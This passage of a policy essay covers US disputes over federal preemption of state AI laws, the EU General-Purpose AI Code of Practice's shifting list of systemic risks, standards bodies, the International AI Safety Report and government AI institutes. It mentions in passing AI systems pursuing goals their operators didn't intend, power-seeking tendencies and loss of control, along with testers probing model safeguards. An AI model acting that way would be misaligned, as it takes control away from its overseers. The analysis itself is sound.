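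The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis supports part of this argument. Many state laws place duties on both developers and users, or require a risk assessment before anyone uses the system, so courts would have had trouble sorting them. California's AB 1018 was a bill of this kind. But the letter overstates the draft's reach when it says the draft was no narrower than earlier attempts and calls it a federal ban on state AI regulation. The Forum judged the draft "far narrower" than the 2025 moratorium.

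The signatories also had an objection that didn't depend on how courts would read one word. They thought Congress should pass the draft's good provisions on their merits, without making the public give up state laws in exchange. They said that even with those provisions, the draft would not require any company to make its product safe. They wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

Safety groups had objected within hours of the draft's release. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns on emerging technologies, especially AI, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said it would turn the existing minimum into a federal maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. ARI had already launched advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention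 to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed it, saying that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

Each side borrowed the other's examples. Steinhauser complained that the draft did less than state laws on child safety and consumer protection, and Carson talked about families and communities. The letter from consumer and labour groups warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and of chemical and biological weapons, as well as biased hiring. It is hard to tell from this whether anyone had changed their priorities, because both sides had good reason to use whatever examples might help them win over a wavering member of Congress or save state employment laws.

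They did agree on a principle, though. Steinhauser wanted federal protection to match whatever Congress overrode, and the letter demanded "far stronger protections" in each area where state laws would disappear. Neither version mentions a particular harm, so people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction can accept both. The shared principle is an incompletely theorized agreement about which government may regulate AI, and it leaves open what that government should regulate first.

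### Who signed with whom

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the letter and published it on 18 June (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The group had also led a campaign against the earlier moratorium attempts. The signatories include AI Now, Data & Society and Access Now, which are close to the ethics camp, and large unions such as the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Communications Workers of America. Parents' groups, musicians and environmental organisations also signed.

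The Alliance for Secure AI is the only well-known safety organisation that signed the letter. ARI, Encode, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute did not. Their absence doesn't mean they supported the draft, since ARI was already campaigning against it and the letter cites ARI in its notes. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, didn't sign either, though Hendrix names both among the critics. Some organisations may prefer to negotiate alone, and a group that hopes to improve a bill has a reason not to sign a letter asking Congress to reject it.

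The number of signatures also calls for some caution, since the list includes the "Minnesota House of Representatives" and the "Minnesota State Senate", presumably because individual members gave their workplace as their organisation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote a separate letter on 16 June, warning that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont, signed the Demand Progress letter. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who co-chairs a task force on state AI policy with her, signed the legislators' letter.

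Many of the organisations that had supported both of California's 2025 bills signed the letter, including Economic Security California Action and Common Sense Media. SEIU and TechEquity, the national union and the parent organisation behind two other supporters, also signed, as did the Tech Oversight Project. These groups had helped to pass SB 53, so the draft threatened a law they had worked for. This is some evidence of a lasting alliance, but little of the letter is about SB 53. Most of it defends other laws, including rules on self-driving cars and on AI imitations of performers.

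The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 drew a different mix of groups. Its organisers include the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which did not sign the June letter, and the American Federation of Teachers and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which did. The teachers' union therefore worked with organisations concerned about extinction on one document and with AI Now on another. Unions and groups with broad interests often link the camps in this way.

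Such links can commit people to very little, as the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington showed in September. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon could both demand tight restrictions there because nobody had to write a bill. They have opposing policies on China, which a single statute could not easily have combined. AI Now's separate assembly a month later is weak evidence of a quarrel, since the organisers may have wanted different audiences.

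### The July bill and the critics it won over

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary says the clause is aimed at existing laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States could still protect minors, regulate people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

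The federal rules became more elaborate. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an outside organisation to assess them continually. An emergency order from the commerce secretary would initially last up to 45 days. The bill also restored the requirement that the deaths or damage come from a single incident.

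This version persuaded Public Knowledge to support the bill. In June the group had warned that preemption would block even light state rules on AI transparency. In July, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, the narrower clause answered its central concern, and it later called the bill "the best proposal (so far)". Public Knowledge is a consumer organisation, so a general tendency to put extinction risk ahead of everyday harm can't explain its support. It supported a bill on catastrophic risk once the bill no longer threatened state laws on privacy and consumer protection.

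Encode had not signed the June letter. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, now called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. His comment appears in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, with praise from eight other organisations, including Secure AI Now and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing frontier AI. None of the nine campaigns mainly on discrimination or labour. A sponsor naturally selects favourable comments, so this list doesn't show how many ethics groups disliked the bill.

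ARI was less satisfied. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson complained that the bill would override state laws immediately, even though he expected the market for auditors to take years to develop. In the meantime, companies could face neither state rules nor a working federal audit. AVERI shared his concern about the gap. Carson also objected that preemption no longer had an end date, and that loose drafting might endanger state laws protecting patients and consumers. ARI separately criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a breach of the new rules. By then the July bill had divided safety organisations. Encode and ARI wanted many of the same protections but disagreed about how much the bill had improved.

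Trahan answered some of these criticisms on 19 November with a new outline, which she called "floor preemption". It would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Someone would still have to decide which law protects people more. For example, the June draft would usually have given a developer 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours. But the draft also covered some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, while the state laws require actual harm in some cases. A judge comparing whole laws would have to weigh New York's shorter deadline against the draft's broader coverage. A judge comparing them clause by clause could keep the stricter part of each, which would leave companies with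 the patchwork of rules they want to avoid.

### How much a federal bill should cover

The bill's drafters also had to decide which harms to include. Trahan told Hendrix that the June draft was "not the one AI framework to rule them all", but concentrated on catastrophic risks and near-term effects on workers. When the drafters split it into separate bills, the worker provisions and the safety rules ended up in different ones. Saxena reports that the original could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so one reason for the split was to help the legislation advance. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee, while the FRONTIER Act waited for a hearing in Energy and Commerce. By mid-September none had reached the House floor.

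Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, prioritized catastrophic risk that month, including cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals their operators didn't intend. He and 106 other Democrats asked the House speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. If broad enough, the duty of care that Senate negotiators were considering could also help people harmed by ordinary chatbots, while an audit limited to catastrophic risk would not.

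Children's use of chatbots was a separate subject of negotiation, with five major federal bills on it by June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That month, Axios reported that the White House was offering to support other laws in exchange for preempting some state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the talks. The package included the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks, and the NO FAKES Act, which would make AI companies liable for using someone's voice or likeness without permission. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that the package would override all state laws on AI or child safety.

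The benefits Axios listed for this trade went to parents and performers and addressed neither camp's main demands. But several groups that speak for parents and performers had signed the June letter, including ParentsTogether Action, the Songwriters Guild of America and the National Association of Voice Actors. They were rejecting the Obernolte-Trahan draft and might have viewed Blackburn's offer differently. Still, they had joined a campaign that asked Congress to pass good provisions without preemption, and accepting her offer would have meant abandoning that demand.

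A broader federal bill carries a risk for the ethics camp, because Congress may override state law on any subject it regulates. A federal chapter on hiring software could give applicants a right they now lack in most states, or it could replace a strong state law with a weak national one. Groups that already have useful state laws may therefore prefer a federal bill that leaves out their subject. Public Knowledge's support for a narrow bill fits this reasoning, although the group also praised the bill's content.

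Fiefia suggested such a division of labour at a panel in Washington on 1 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Congress would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states would handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said the aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

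Fiefia's own bill shows how his division could undo part of a state law. His 2026 proposal in Utah would have made the largest developers publish a safety plan and, if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots, a child protection plan too. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate. If the bill had passed, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July could have blocked the requirement for a general safety plan but kept the one for a child protection plan, even though Utah had addressed both kinds of harm in one law.

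### Has either camp taken a deal for itself alone?

A clean test of the divide would be a bill that gave one camp the rules it wanted and cancelled the other camp's laws. None of the main proposals in Congress quite did this. The 2025 moratorium threatened both camps' state laws and gave neither camp comparable protections. The later bills mostly replaced the safety camp's state laws with federal rules on the same subject.

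The June draft came closest to testing whether the ethics camp would stand by the safety camp. Its sponsors promised to leave state laws on hiring, housing and credit alone, but AI Now, unions and consumer groups still opposed it, even though it included layoff notices that unions might have liked. They didn't trust the promise to hold, which is enough to explain their opposition, though loyalty to the safety camp may also have played a part.

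In the safety camp, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI rejected the same draft, even though it included the independent audits that California had removed from SB 53. They also had a self-interested reason to reject it, since it would have frozen the state laws they cared about most. But self-interest does not fully explain Steinhauser's complaint about child safety.

The closest thing to an acceptance is the support that Encode, Secure AI Now and AVERI gave the FRONTIER Act. The bill focused on catastrophic risk, and their published comments did not ask for anything on discrimination. The narrower bill was meant to leave the ethics camp's state laws intact, so supporting it did not betray that camp. But it repeated the pattern in California, where safety organisations worked on their own bill while support across the divide came mainly from consumer and labour groups.

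The groups fighting preemption have mounted a lasting joint defence of state AI laws and agreed on a minimum condition for any federal law. They have not agreed on what that law should do about hiring software, or on whether they would give up a frontier AI bill to protect an anti-discrimination law.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but their 56 Senate seats are too few to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto, so Trahan will probably need Republican votes. Her outline drops much of what Obernolte and the technology companies hoped to gain from preemption. If they ask for something in its place, overriding state laws on automated decisions, such as Colorado's, is an obvious candidate.

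## Deciding which harms count in codes, standards and official reports

Legislators often pass a law requiring companies to manage "risks" and leave experts to define the word in codes of practice, technical standards and official reports. Few voters read these documents, but companies plan their work around them. A company has to test its product for each harm the documents list, decide how much of that harm is acceptable, and defend the decision to a regulator. It can usually ignore harms that aren't listed.

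The AI ethics and AI safety camps can therefore agree on every step of a procedure and still disagree about which harms it should cover. This happened in the EU between November 2024 and July 2025, while experts wrote a code of practice for developers of the most capable AI models.

### The two structures of the EU AI Act

One part of the AI Act regulates specific uses of AI. It classes a system as high-risk if the system helps decide matters such as hiring, credit, school admissions or border control, or is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, suppliers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

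The other part regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's order.

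It would be tidy if the rules on uses belonged to the ethics camp and the rules on models to the safety camp, but the Act doesn't divide harms that way. It defines a systemic risk by three conditions:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
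- It can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model.

Fundamental rights in EU law include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so this part of the Act also covered concerns of the ethics camp.

The Act supports the convergence thesis in one respect, since both camps can want developers to show that they have looked for dangers and dealt with them. But developers still need to know which dangers to look for, and the Act left much of that decision to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

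### Four versions of one list

Independent experts wrote the Code for the EU's AI Office, taking comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns about losing control of AI, chaired one of the working groups. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of technology companies' power, chaired another.

The AI Office published the first draft of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice on 14 November 2024 (Flynn, *First draft released of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The draft's list of six systemic risks included large-scale illegal discrimination alongside biological weapons and loss of control (Mondaq, *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The drafters suggested there might be others, such as risks to public health (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes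 a first draft*).

The second draft, of 19 December, classed nuclear risks and loss of oversight as "systemic risks", and risks to fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security as "additional risks for consideration". Critics said this hierarchy contradicted the Act's definition of systemic risk and made it optional to consider even large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, in March 2025, neither discrimination nor privacy was on the compulsory list. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, called the draft a step backwards in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

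| Version | Main list | Discrimination and other fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination was one of the six main risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Systemic risks", including nuclear risks and loss of oversight | Fundamental rights were among the "additional risks for consideration" |
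| Third draft, March 2025 | "Selected" systemic risks | Discrimination and privacy were on an optional list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Companies must consider these rights, then decide whether any risk to them is systemic |

Another part of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) still covered bias. Developers would have documented any methods they used to deal with identifiable biases in their training data. The AI Office and national authorities could ask for this information, but a company building hiring software on a developer's model had no guarantee of receiving it under the draft.

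### The legal argument for leaving discrimination out

The people who wrote the third draft did not deny that discrimination was serious. As CDT reconstructs their reasoning, a systemic risk has to come from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. Much weaker models discriminate too, so discrimination generally fails this test. The drafters thought other laws could deal with it better, including the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, the EU's data protection law, and its laws on online platforms and digital markets.

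CDT replied that, under the Act, systemic risk also grows with a model's reach. Suppose an old model treats speakers of a regional dialect unfairly in 10% of conversations and has a million users who speak it, while a new model does so in 5% but has 200 million. If each user has one conversation, the number of people treated unfairly rises from 100,000 to 10 million. A test based only on new capabilities would miss this increase.

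Some bias can also get worse as models become more capable. CDT cites research in which larger language models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

It also found gaps in the laws that were supposed to cover discrimination instead:

- A company can build a product on a systemic-risk model without the product counting as high-risk, in which case the high-risk rules don't apply.
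- Where they do apply, the supplier has to reduce only the risks it can reasonably deal with through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. It may be unable to change the underlying model.
- The platform law's duty to assess risks to rights covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital markets law contains no such assessment.

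The drafters' reading was reasonable, because the definition requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities as well as to have a large effect. But CDT had the better argument about what legislators intended. The Act's explanatory recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk, which would be odd if the definition ruled them out. The drafters' test also raised doubts about their own list, which included manipulation and cyberattacks, because people used weaker models for those too. They could answer that those dangers grow with capability, but the dialect research suggests that some discrimination does too.

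One practical argument for a short list was that developers need a test for each risk on it and a level they will not exceed. An auditor can check hiring software for discrimination by comparing selection rates, but a general-purpose model has no applicants until someone builds a product with it. Researchers can still give a model pairs of requests that differ only in dialect, so the difficulty is more a reason to develop better tests than to leave discrimination off the list.

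### What rights groups, safety researchers and companies wanted

Civil society groups taking part in the drafting objected to the optional list in a joint letter, published by 5Rights Foundation as *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They complained that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had identified itself, and that the developer could refuse to tell its customers about optional risks it had not selected. They also warned that if the Code became a model for later technical standards, the people writing those standards would start from a text that mentioned fundamental rights only as background information.

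The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had sat on three of the working groups, said the third draft moved further from the spirit of the Act. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works with video, said the drafters had put reducing companies' workload ahead of protecting rights, and had weakened safeguards "to no clear purpose".

The claim that safety researchers pushed discrimination off the list is harder to support. Bengio's role gave the camp influence, but several people shared responsibility for the text, and the drafters gave a legal reason for their decision. Some of the camp's own research also counted discrimination as a systemic risk. In December 2024, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorted the systemic risks mentioned in the AI Act into four categories for a survey of experts, including harmful bias and discrimination.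 *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of academic literature, has separate categories for discrimination and for violations of fundamental rights. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute led both papers.

Companies also disagreed with each other. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) welcomed the first draft as an important step towards transparency, accountability and safe deployment. Google's public complaints in early 2025 were mainly about copyright and testing by outsiders. A shorter list of harms suited any company that wanted less work, whatever it thought about discrimination. The ethics camp may therefore have lost more to commercial pressure than to the safety camp.

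### What the final Code requires

The final safety chapter contains fewer commitments than the third draft (Freshfields, *The final general-purpose AI code of practice*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways a risk can enter a company's assessment.

The short route applies to the four risks in the table. Every company that signs this chapter must assess each of them for every model with systemic risk. The company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk, and compares the estimate with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must complete the process before putting the model on the market, and report to the AI Office.

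All other risks take the long route. The company lists possible risks in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, it must draw on examples in the Code, which include discrimination, privacy, the environment, child sexual abuse material, concentration of power and animal welfare. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic and puts those through the same assessment as the compulsory four.

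Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives worse career advice to people who write in a regional dialect. The developer has to consider discrimination, because the Code names it. But it might conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since weaker models have the same flaw, and assess it no further. It can't dismiss loss of control this way, even if its engineers think the danger is absurd.

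This is still an improvement on the third draft for the ethics camp, since companies must now consider risks to rights. "Discriminatory bias" also appears in the same list as power-seeking, among the model tendencies that could cause a systemic risk. The compulsory entry on manipulation mentions fundamental rights and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise, but says the compulsory list mostly covers traditional AI safety concerns.

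The five areas could attract agreement partly because people could include a harm, such as a threat to animal welfare, without saying how a company should measure it or when it would justify delaying a model.

The Code limits a company's freedom to dismiss a risk. Signatories have to interpret its list of risks in good faith, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a company wrongly dropped discrimination. CDT points out that the "serious incidents" developers must report under the Act include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. A developer might therefore have to report discrimination that it had decided not to test for.

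Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must still comply with the Act. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### How standards committees reach consensus

For high-risk uses, much of the detail is left to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing standards at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching parts of the Act. A clause on testing hiring software for bias could therefore matter more to the software's supplier than the legal provision it implements.

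National standards bodies send delegates to the committee and experts to its working groups. The experts draft a text, and the national bodies circulate it for public comment and vote on it. Larger countries' votes count for more. There are normally two votes, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed late AI standards to skip the second if they did well in the first.

In this work, "consensus" means that no important interest keeps opposing a substantial point after the committee has tried to reconcile conflicting views. It does not require unanimity. A group that can attend every meeting and keep objecting therefore has much more influence than one that sends a letter.

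Standards committees favour people whose employers pay them to attend. An expert who gives one day a week for three years gives about 150 working days. A large company can treat this as a normal business expense, while a charity with five staff loses a fifth of one employee's time. Some national standards bodies also charge for membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies.

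The EU pays organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses to take part in European standards work. They can comment on drafts but cannot vote on the final text. Small safety organisations are also short of time and money, and some contribute research instead. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) catalogues both short-term and long-term risks for people writing standards. It can be this broad because its users don't have to act on every entry.

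A standard has "normative" parts, which companies must follow if they claim to comply, and "informative" parts, which only give advice. An expert who can't persuade the committee to require action on a harm may still get it into an informative annex. Everyone can then support the document, but a company can comply without acting on the advice.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own list

Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how a company organises its work and sets few requirements for the company's products. Delegates from national bodies wrote it, and in ISO votes each participating country has one vote, whatever its size.

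A company following the standard first decides which of its activities to cover and sets its own objectives for AI. It identifies risks to those objectives and assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. It then chooses from 38 controls, such as documenting where data comes from, and has to justify leaving any out. An outside certifier can check that the company has done this.

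An informative annex to the standard suggests objectives that cover concerns from both AI ethics and AI safety, including fairness, privacy, safety, security and environmental impact. But the standard sets no limit on biased decisions, and no level of dangerous capability at which a company must stop.

A hiring-software supplier might concentrate on complaints that could drive away customers, and a frontier developer might treat loss of control as too speculative to test. Both could still earn the certificate if each followed its own procedure and gave reasons.

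So the standard avoids a public choice between harms, but someone inside each company still makes that choice. This is a problem for both camps, because neither the rejected applicant nor the safety researcher is likely to take part in the decision. The duty to consider effects on people outside the company helps a little, since managers can't look only at profits, but they still decide what to do about those effects.

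The EU wants a firmer list of harms for high-risk systems. JTC 21 has been drafting a separate quality-management standard around the AI Act's requirements. This makes health, safety and fundamental rights part of the task from the start, rather than goals a company may choose. The committee still has to turn them into tests, and setting a number for the largest acceptable gap between groups would start a new argument.

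### The American framework and the order to delete topics

The US government took the broad approach in 2023, when its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST developed the guide over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, and calls it a "consensus resource".

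The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where and how it will use a system, tests it, and decides what to do about the problems it finds. These steps apply equally well to a bank's lending software and to a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

The description of trustworthy AI in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* is just as broad, including safe, secure, accountable, transparent, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. In July 2024, NIST published a companion document on generative AI that listed help with making chemical and biological weapons alongside harmful bias and environmental damage. NIST could include them all because it didn't have to say which to deal with first.

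According to a notice in the online version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The order didn't mention weapons or loss of control. It also didn't name bias, so the agency could keep "fair" as a quality of trustworthy AI while deleting passages that explain who might suffer from unfairness.

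The agency had not finished the revision a year later. In July 2026 its website still included "Govern 3", a section of the framework under which organisations should prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks. In August NIST still described the revised version there as "in progress". It did start other work in April 2026, when it published a concept note for a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

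Deleting words from voluntary guidance can have legal effects when laws refer to that guidance. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination let a company cite its compliance with the latest version of the NIST framework as part of a defence. Had the act survived, a revision of the framework ordered by the White House could have changed what companies needed to do to defend themselves under a state civil-rights law.

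The order is weak evidence about the two camps, since neither asked for it. It does show that broad consensus gives a framework little protection once the government changes. More than 240 organisations had helped write this one, and none of them could veto the order.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

Official reports show governments which harms experts take seriously, though they don't impose duties. The International AI Safety Report originated at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chaired both editions, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations.

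The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covered an unusually wide range of harms from general-purpose AI. Judging by its contents list, bias takes up eight pages and loss of control ten. Bias, the environment, privacy and copyright together fill about 29 of the 87 pages on specific risks. The contributors acknowledged that they still disagreed on major and minor questions about AI's capabilities and risks.

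The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published that February, no longer covered those four subjects as risks in their own right.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability and loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes |
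| Bias, privacy, the environment and copyright | Each had its own section | No separate sections; a footnote says the scope is narrower |
| Market concentration and the global divide in AI research | Each had its own section | No separate sections |
| Risks to human autonomy | No separate section | Has its own section |

After extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high. They also wanted to complement other assessments, including one by the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, which would consider broader concerns such as human rights and fairness.

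This is a reasonable division of labour if the UN panel treats those subjects in equal depth and governments read both reports. It also resembles the argument in the third draft of the EU Code, which left discrimination to other laws. In both cases, the document on the most advanced AI kept the harms that concern the safety camp, while those that concern the ethics camp were left to another report or other laws. The exception is jobs, which the 2026 edition still covers.

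The change can't be explained simply by contributors all coming from one camp. Sayash Kapoor helped write both editions and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser on both, although the two had rejected catastrophic forecasts. Charlotte Stix, who had proposed incompletely theorized agreements between the camps, joined the writing group for the second edition. Contributors don't necessarily agree with a report's scope, but people with a range of positions were willing to work on the narrower version.

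Changing the scope of one document can weaken an argument about another. In March 2025 CDT cited the first edition as evidence that experts internationally regarded privacy and the environment as systemic risks. This was a useful argument because the drafters of the EU Code had to take international approaches into account. Anyone revising the Code now could point to the second edition in reply, even though it contains no finding that the harms it omits had become less serious.

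### Agreement on procedure, disagreement in the annexes

Writing these documents did narrow one part of the dispute. The rights groups that attacked the EU's third draft did not object to scenarios, tests, outside assessors or limits on acceptable risk. CDT praised the rule that developers must define an unacceptable level for each selected risk, and wanted the same protection for fundamental rights. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called the Code a "crucial mechanism". The ethics camp had come to want a procedure that suited the safety camp, which is good evidence that the two were converging on tools.

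The dispute over which harms deserve that procedure mostly moved to optional lists, annexes and footnotes, where it caused less trouble. Harms that the EU's drafters could not agree to make compulsory went into a list for companies to consider. ISO/IEC 42001 puts its possible objectives in an informative annex, and a footnote in the 2026 safety report records what the report leaves out. The EU's rights groups did win a change to an appendix, so companies must now consider discrimination before dismissing it. But they won it by objecting publicly to a draft, and there is little sign that working on the text persuaded the two sides to rank the harms alike.

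Evers found a similar pattern among different participants at an earlier stage of EU policy. *Talking Past Each Other?* compares how the European Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about "ethical" AI. They seemed to agree from 2018 to 2021, when the principles were voluntary, but their real preferences and disagreements emerged once a binding law was in prospect. Evers studied two companies and could not isolate the effect of the proposed law, so the result is suggestive at most, but it fits the documents here fairly well. NIST's voluntary framework and ISO/IEC 42001 could include almost everyone's concerns, while participants fought over each line of the list in the EU Code, which companies use to show that they obey a law.

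The Code's longer list could still influence what companies test for. If the AI Office asks a developer why it left out discrimination and rejects a weak answer, other companies will have a reason to test for it. The rest of the list will matter very little if the Office's staff examine only the four compulsory risks.

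## Setting and changing the mandates of government AI institutes

Several governments have set up AI institutes, small public bodies whose researchers test the most capable models and advise ministers on what they find. Most can't order a company to do anything, but they affect which harms governments act on, because a minister can more easily justify a rule about a danger that public researchers have measured.

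The British and American institutes both began in November 2023 with "Safety" in their names. By mid-2025 both governments had removed the word and changed which harms the institutes were meant to address.

### What an AI institute does

Much of an institute's work is testing. A company gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Staff ask the model technical questions, set it tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network, and try to get round its safeguards. The UK's AI Safety Institute also planned "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with an AI system to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. By May 2026 CAISI, the American institute under its second name, had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it models with weakened safeguards or none, so that staff could see what the models could do.

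Testers are still working out how to examine AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor says older tests of a flight-booking agent checked only whether it booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't look at every step could miss a serious mistake.

Institute staff also write guidance for developers, fund outside research and brief officials. An institute's mandate, the official statement of what it is to work on, determines which harms its staff may study. Its budget and hiring then determine which of those harms they study, because a team of biologists and hackers can't easily switch to studying employment discrimination.

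A mandate could become narrow for at least three reasons, and each would leave different traces:

- **Disagreement between the camps.** Safety researchers would have argued for dropping the ethics camp's subjects, or used senior posts to do so.
- **Direction by elected governments.** Changes would follow ministers' political aims, and might hurt both camps.
- **Limits of measurement.** The subjects that are hardest to test would go first, whoever was in office.

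### The UK institute's founding scope

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute out of a taskforce that it had started with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as minimising surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and lists four areas for early tests:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or weapons
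- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and effects on democracy
- the strength of models' safeguards and security
- loss of control

The original plan for the institute had a place for both the ethics and the safety camps. The government defined AI safety broadly enough to include social and economic harm to individuals. The institute could examine general-purpose models, as well as narrow software with "high potential for harm". It might also develop ways to check training data for bias, and help set up a process for the public to report harm from AI already in use.

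The plan did not guarantee staff for either of them. It said tests would "likely" cover the four areas, and it let the institute adjust its activities within its mission. The government also wanted the institute to do research that nobody else could or would do, and argued that only governments can run national-security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. Universities and charities can study bias without that knowledge. A director who followed this reasoning might move staff from work on discrimination to work on weapons without thinking discrimination any less serious.

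The AI Safety Institute did hire for its broader role. In early 2024, when it had 23 technical researchers, it announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts. But its tests of new models focused on other subjects. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards.

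### From "Safety" to "Security"

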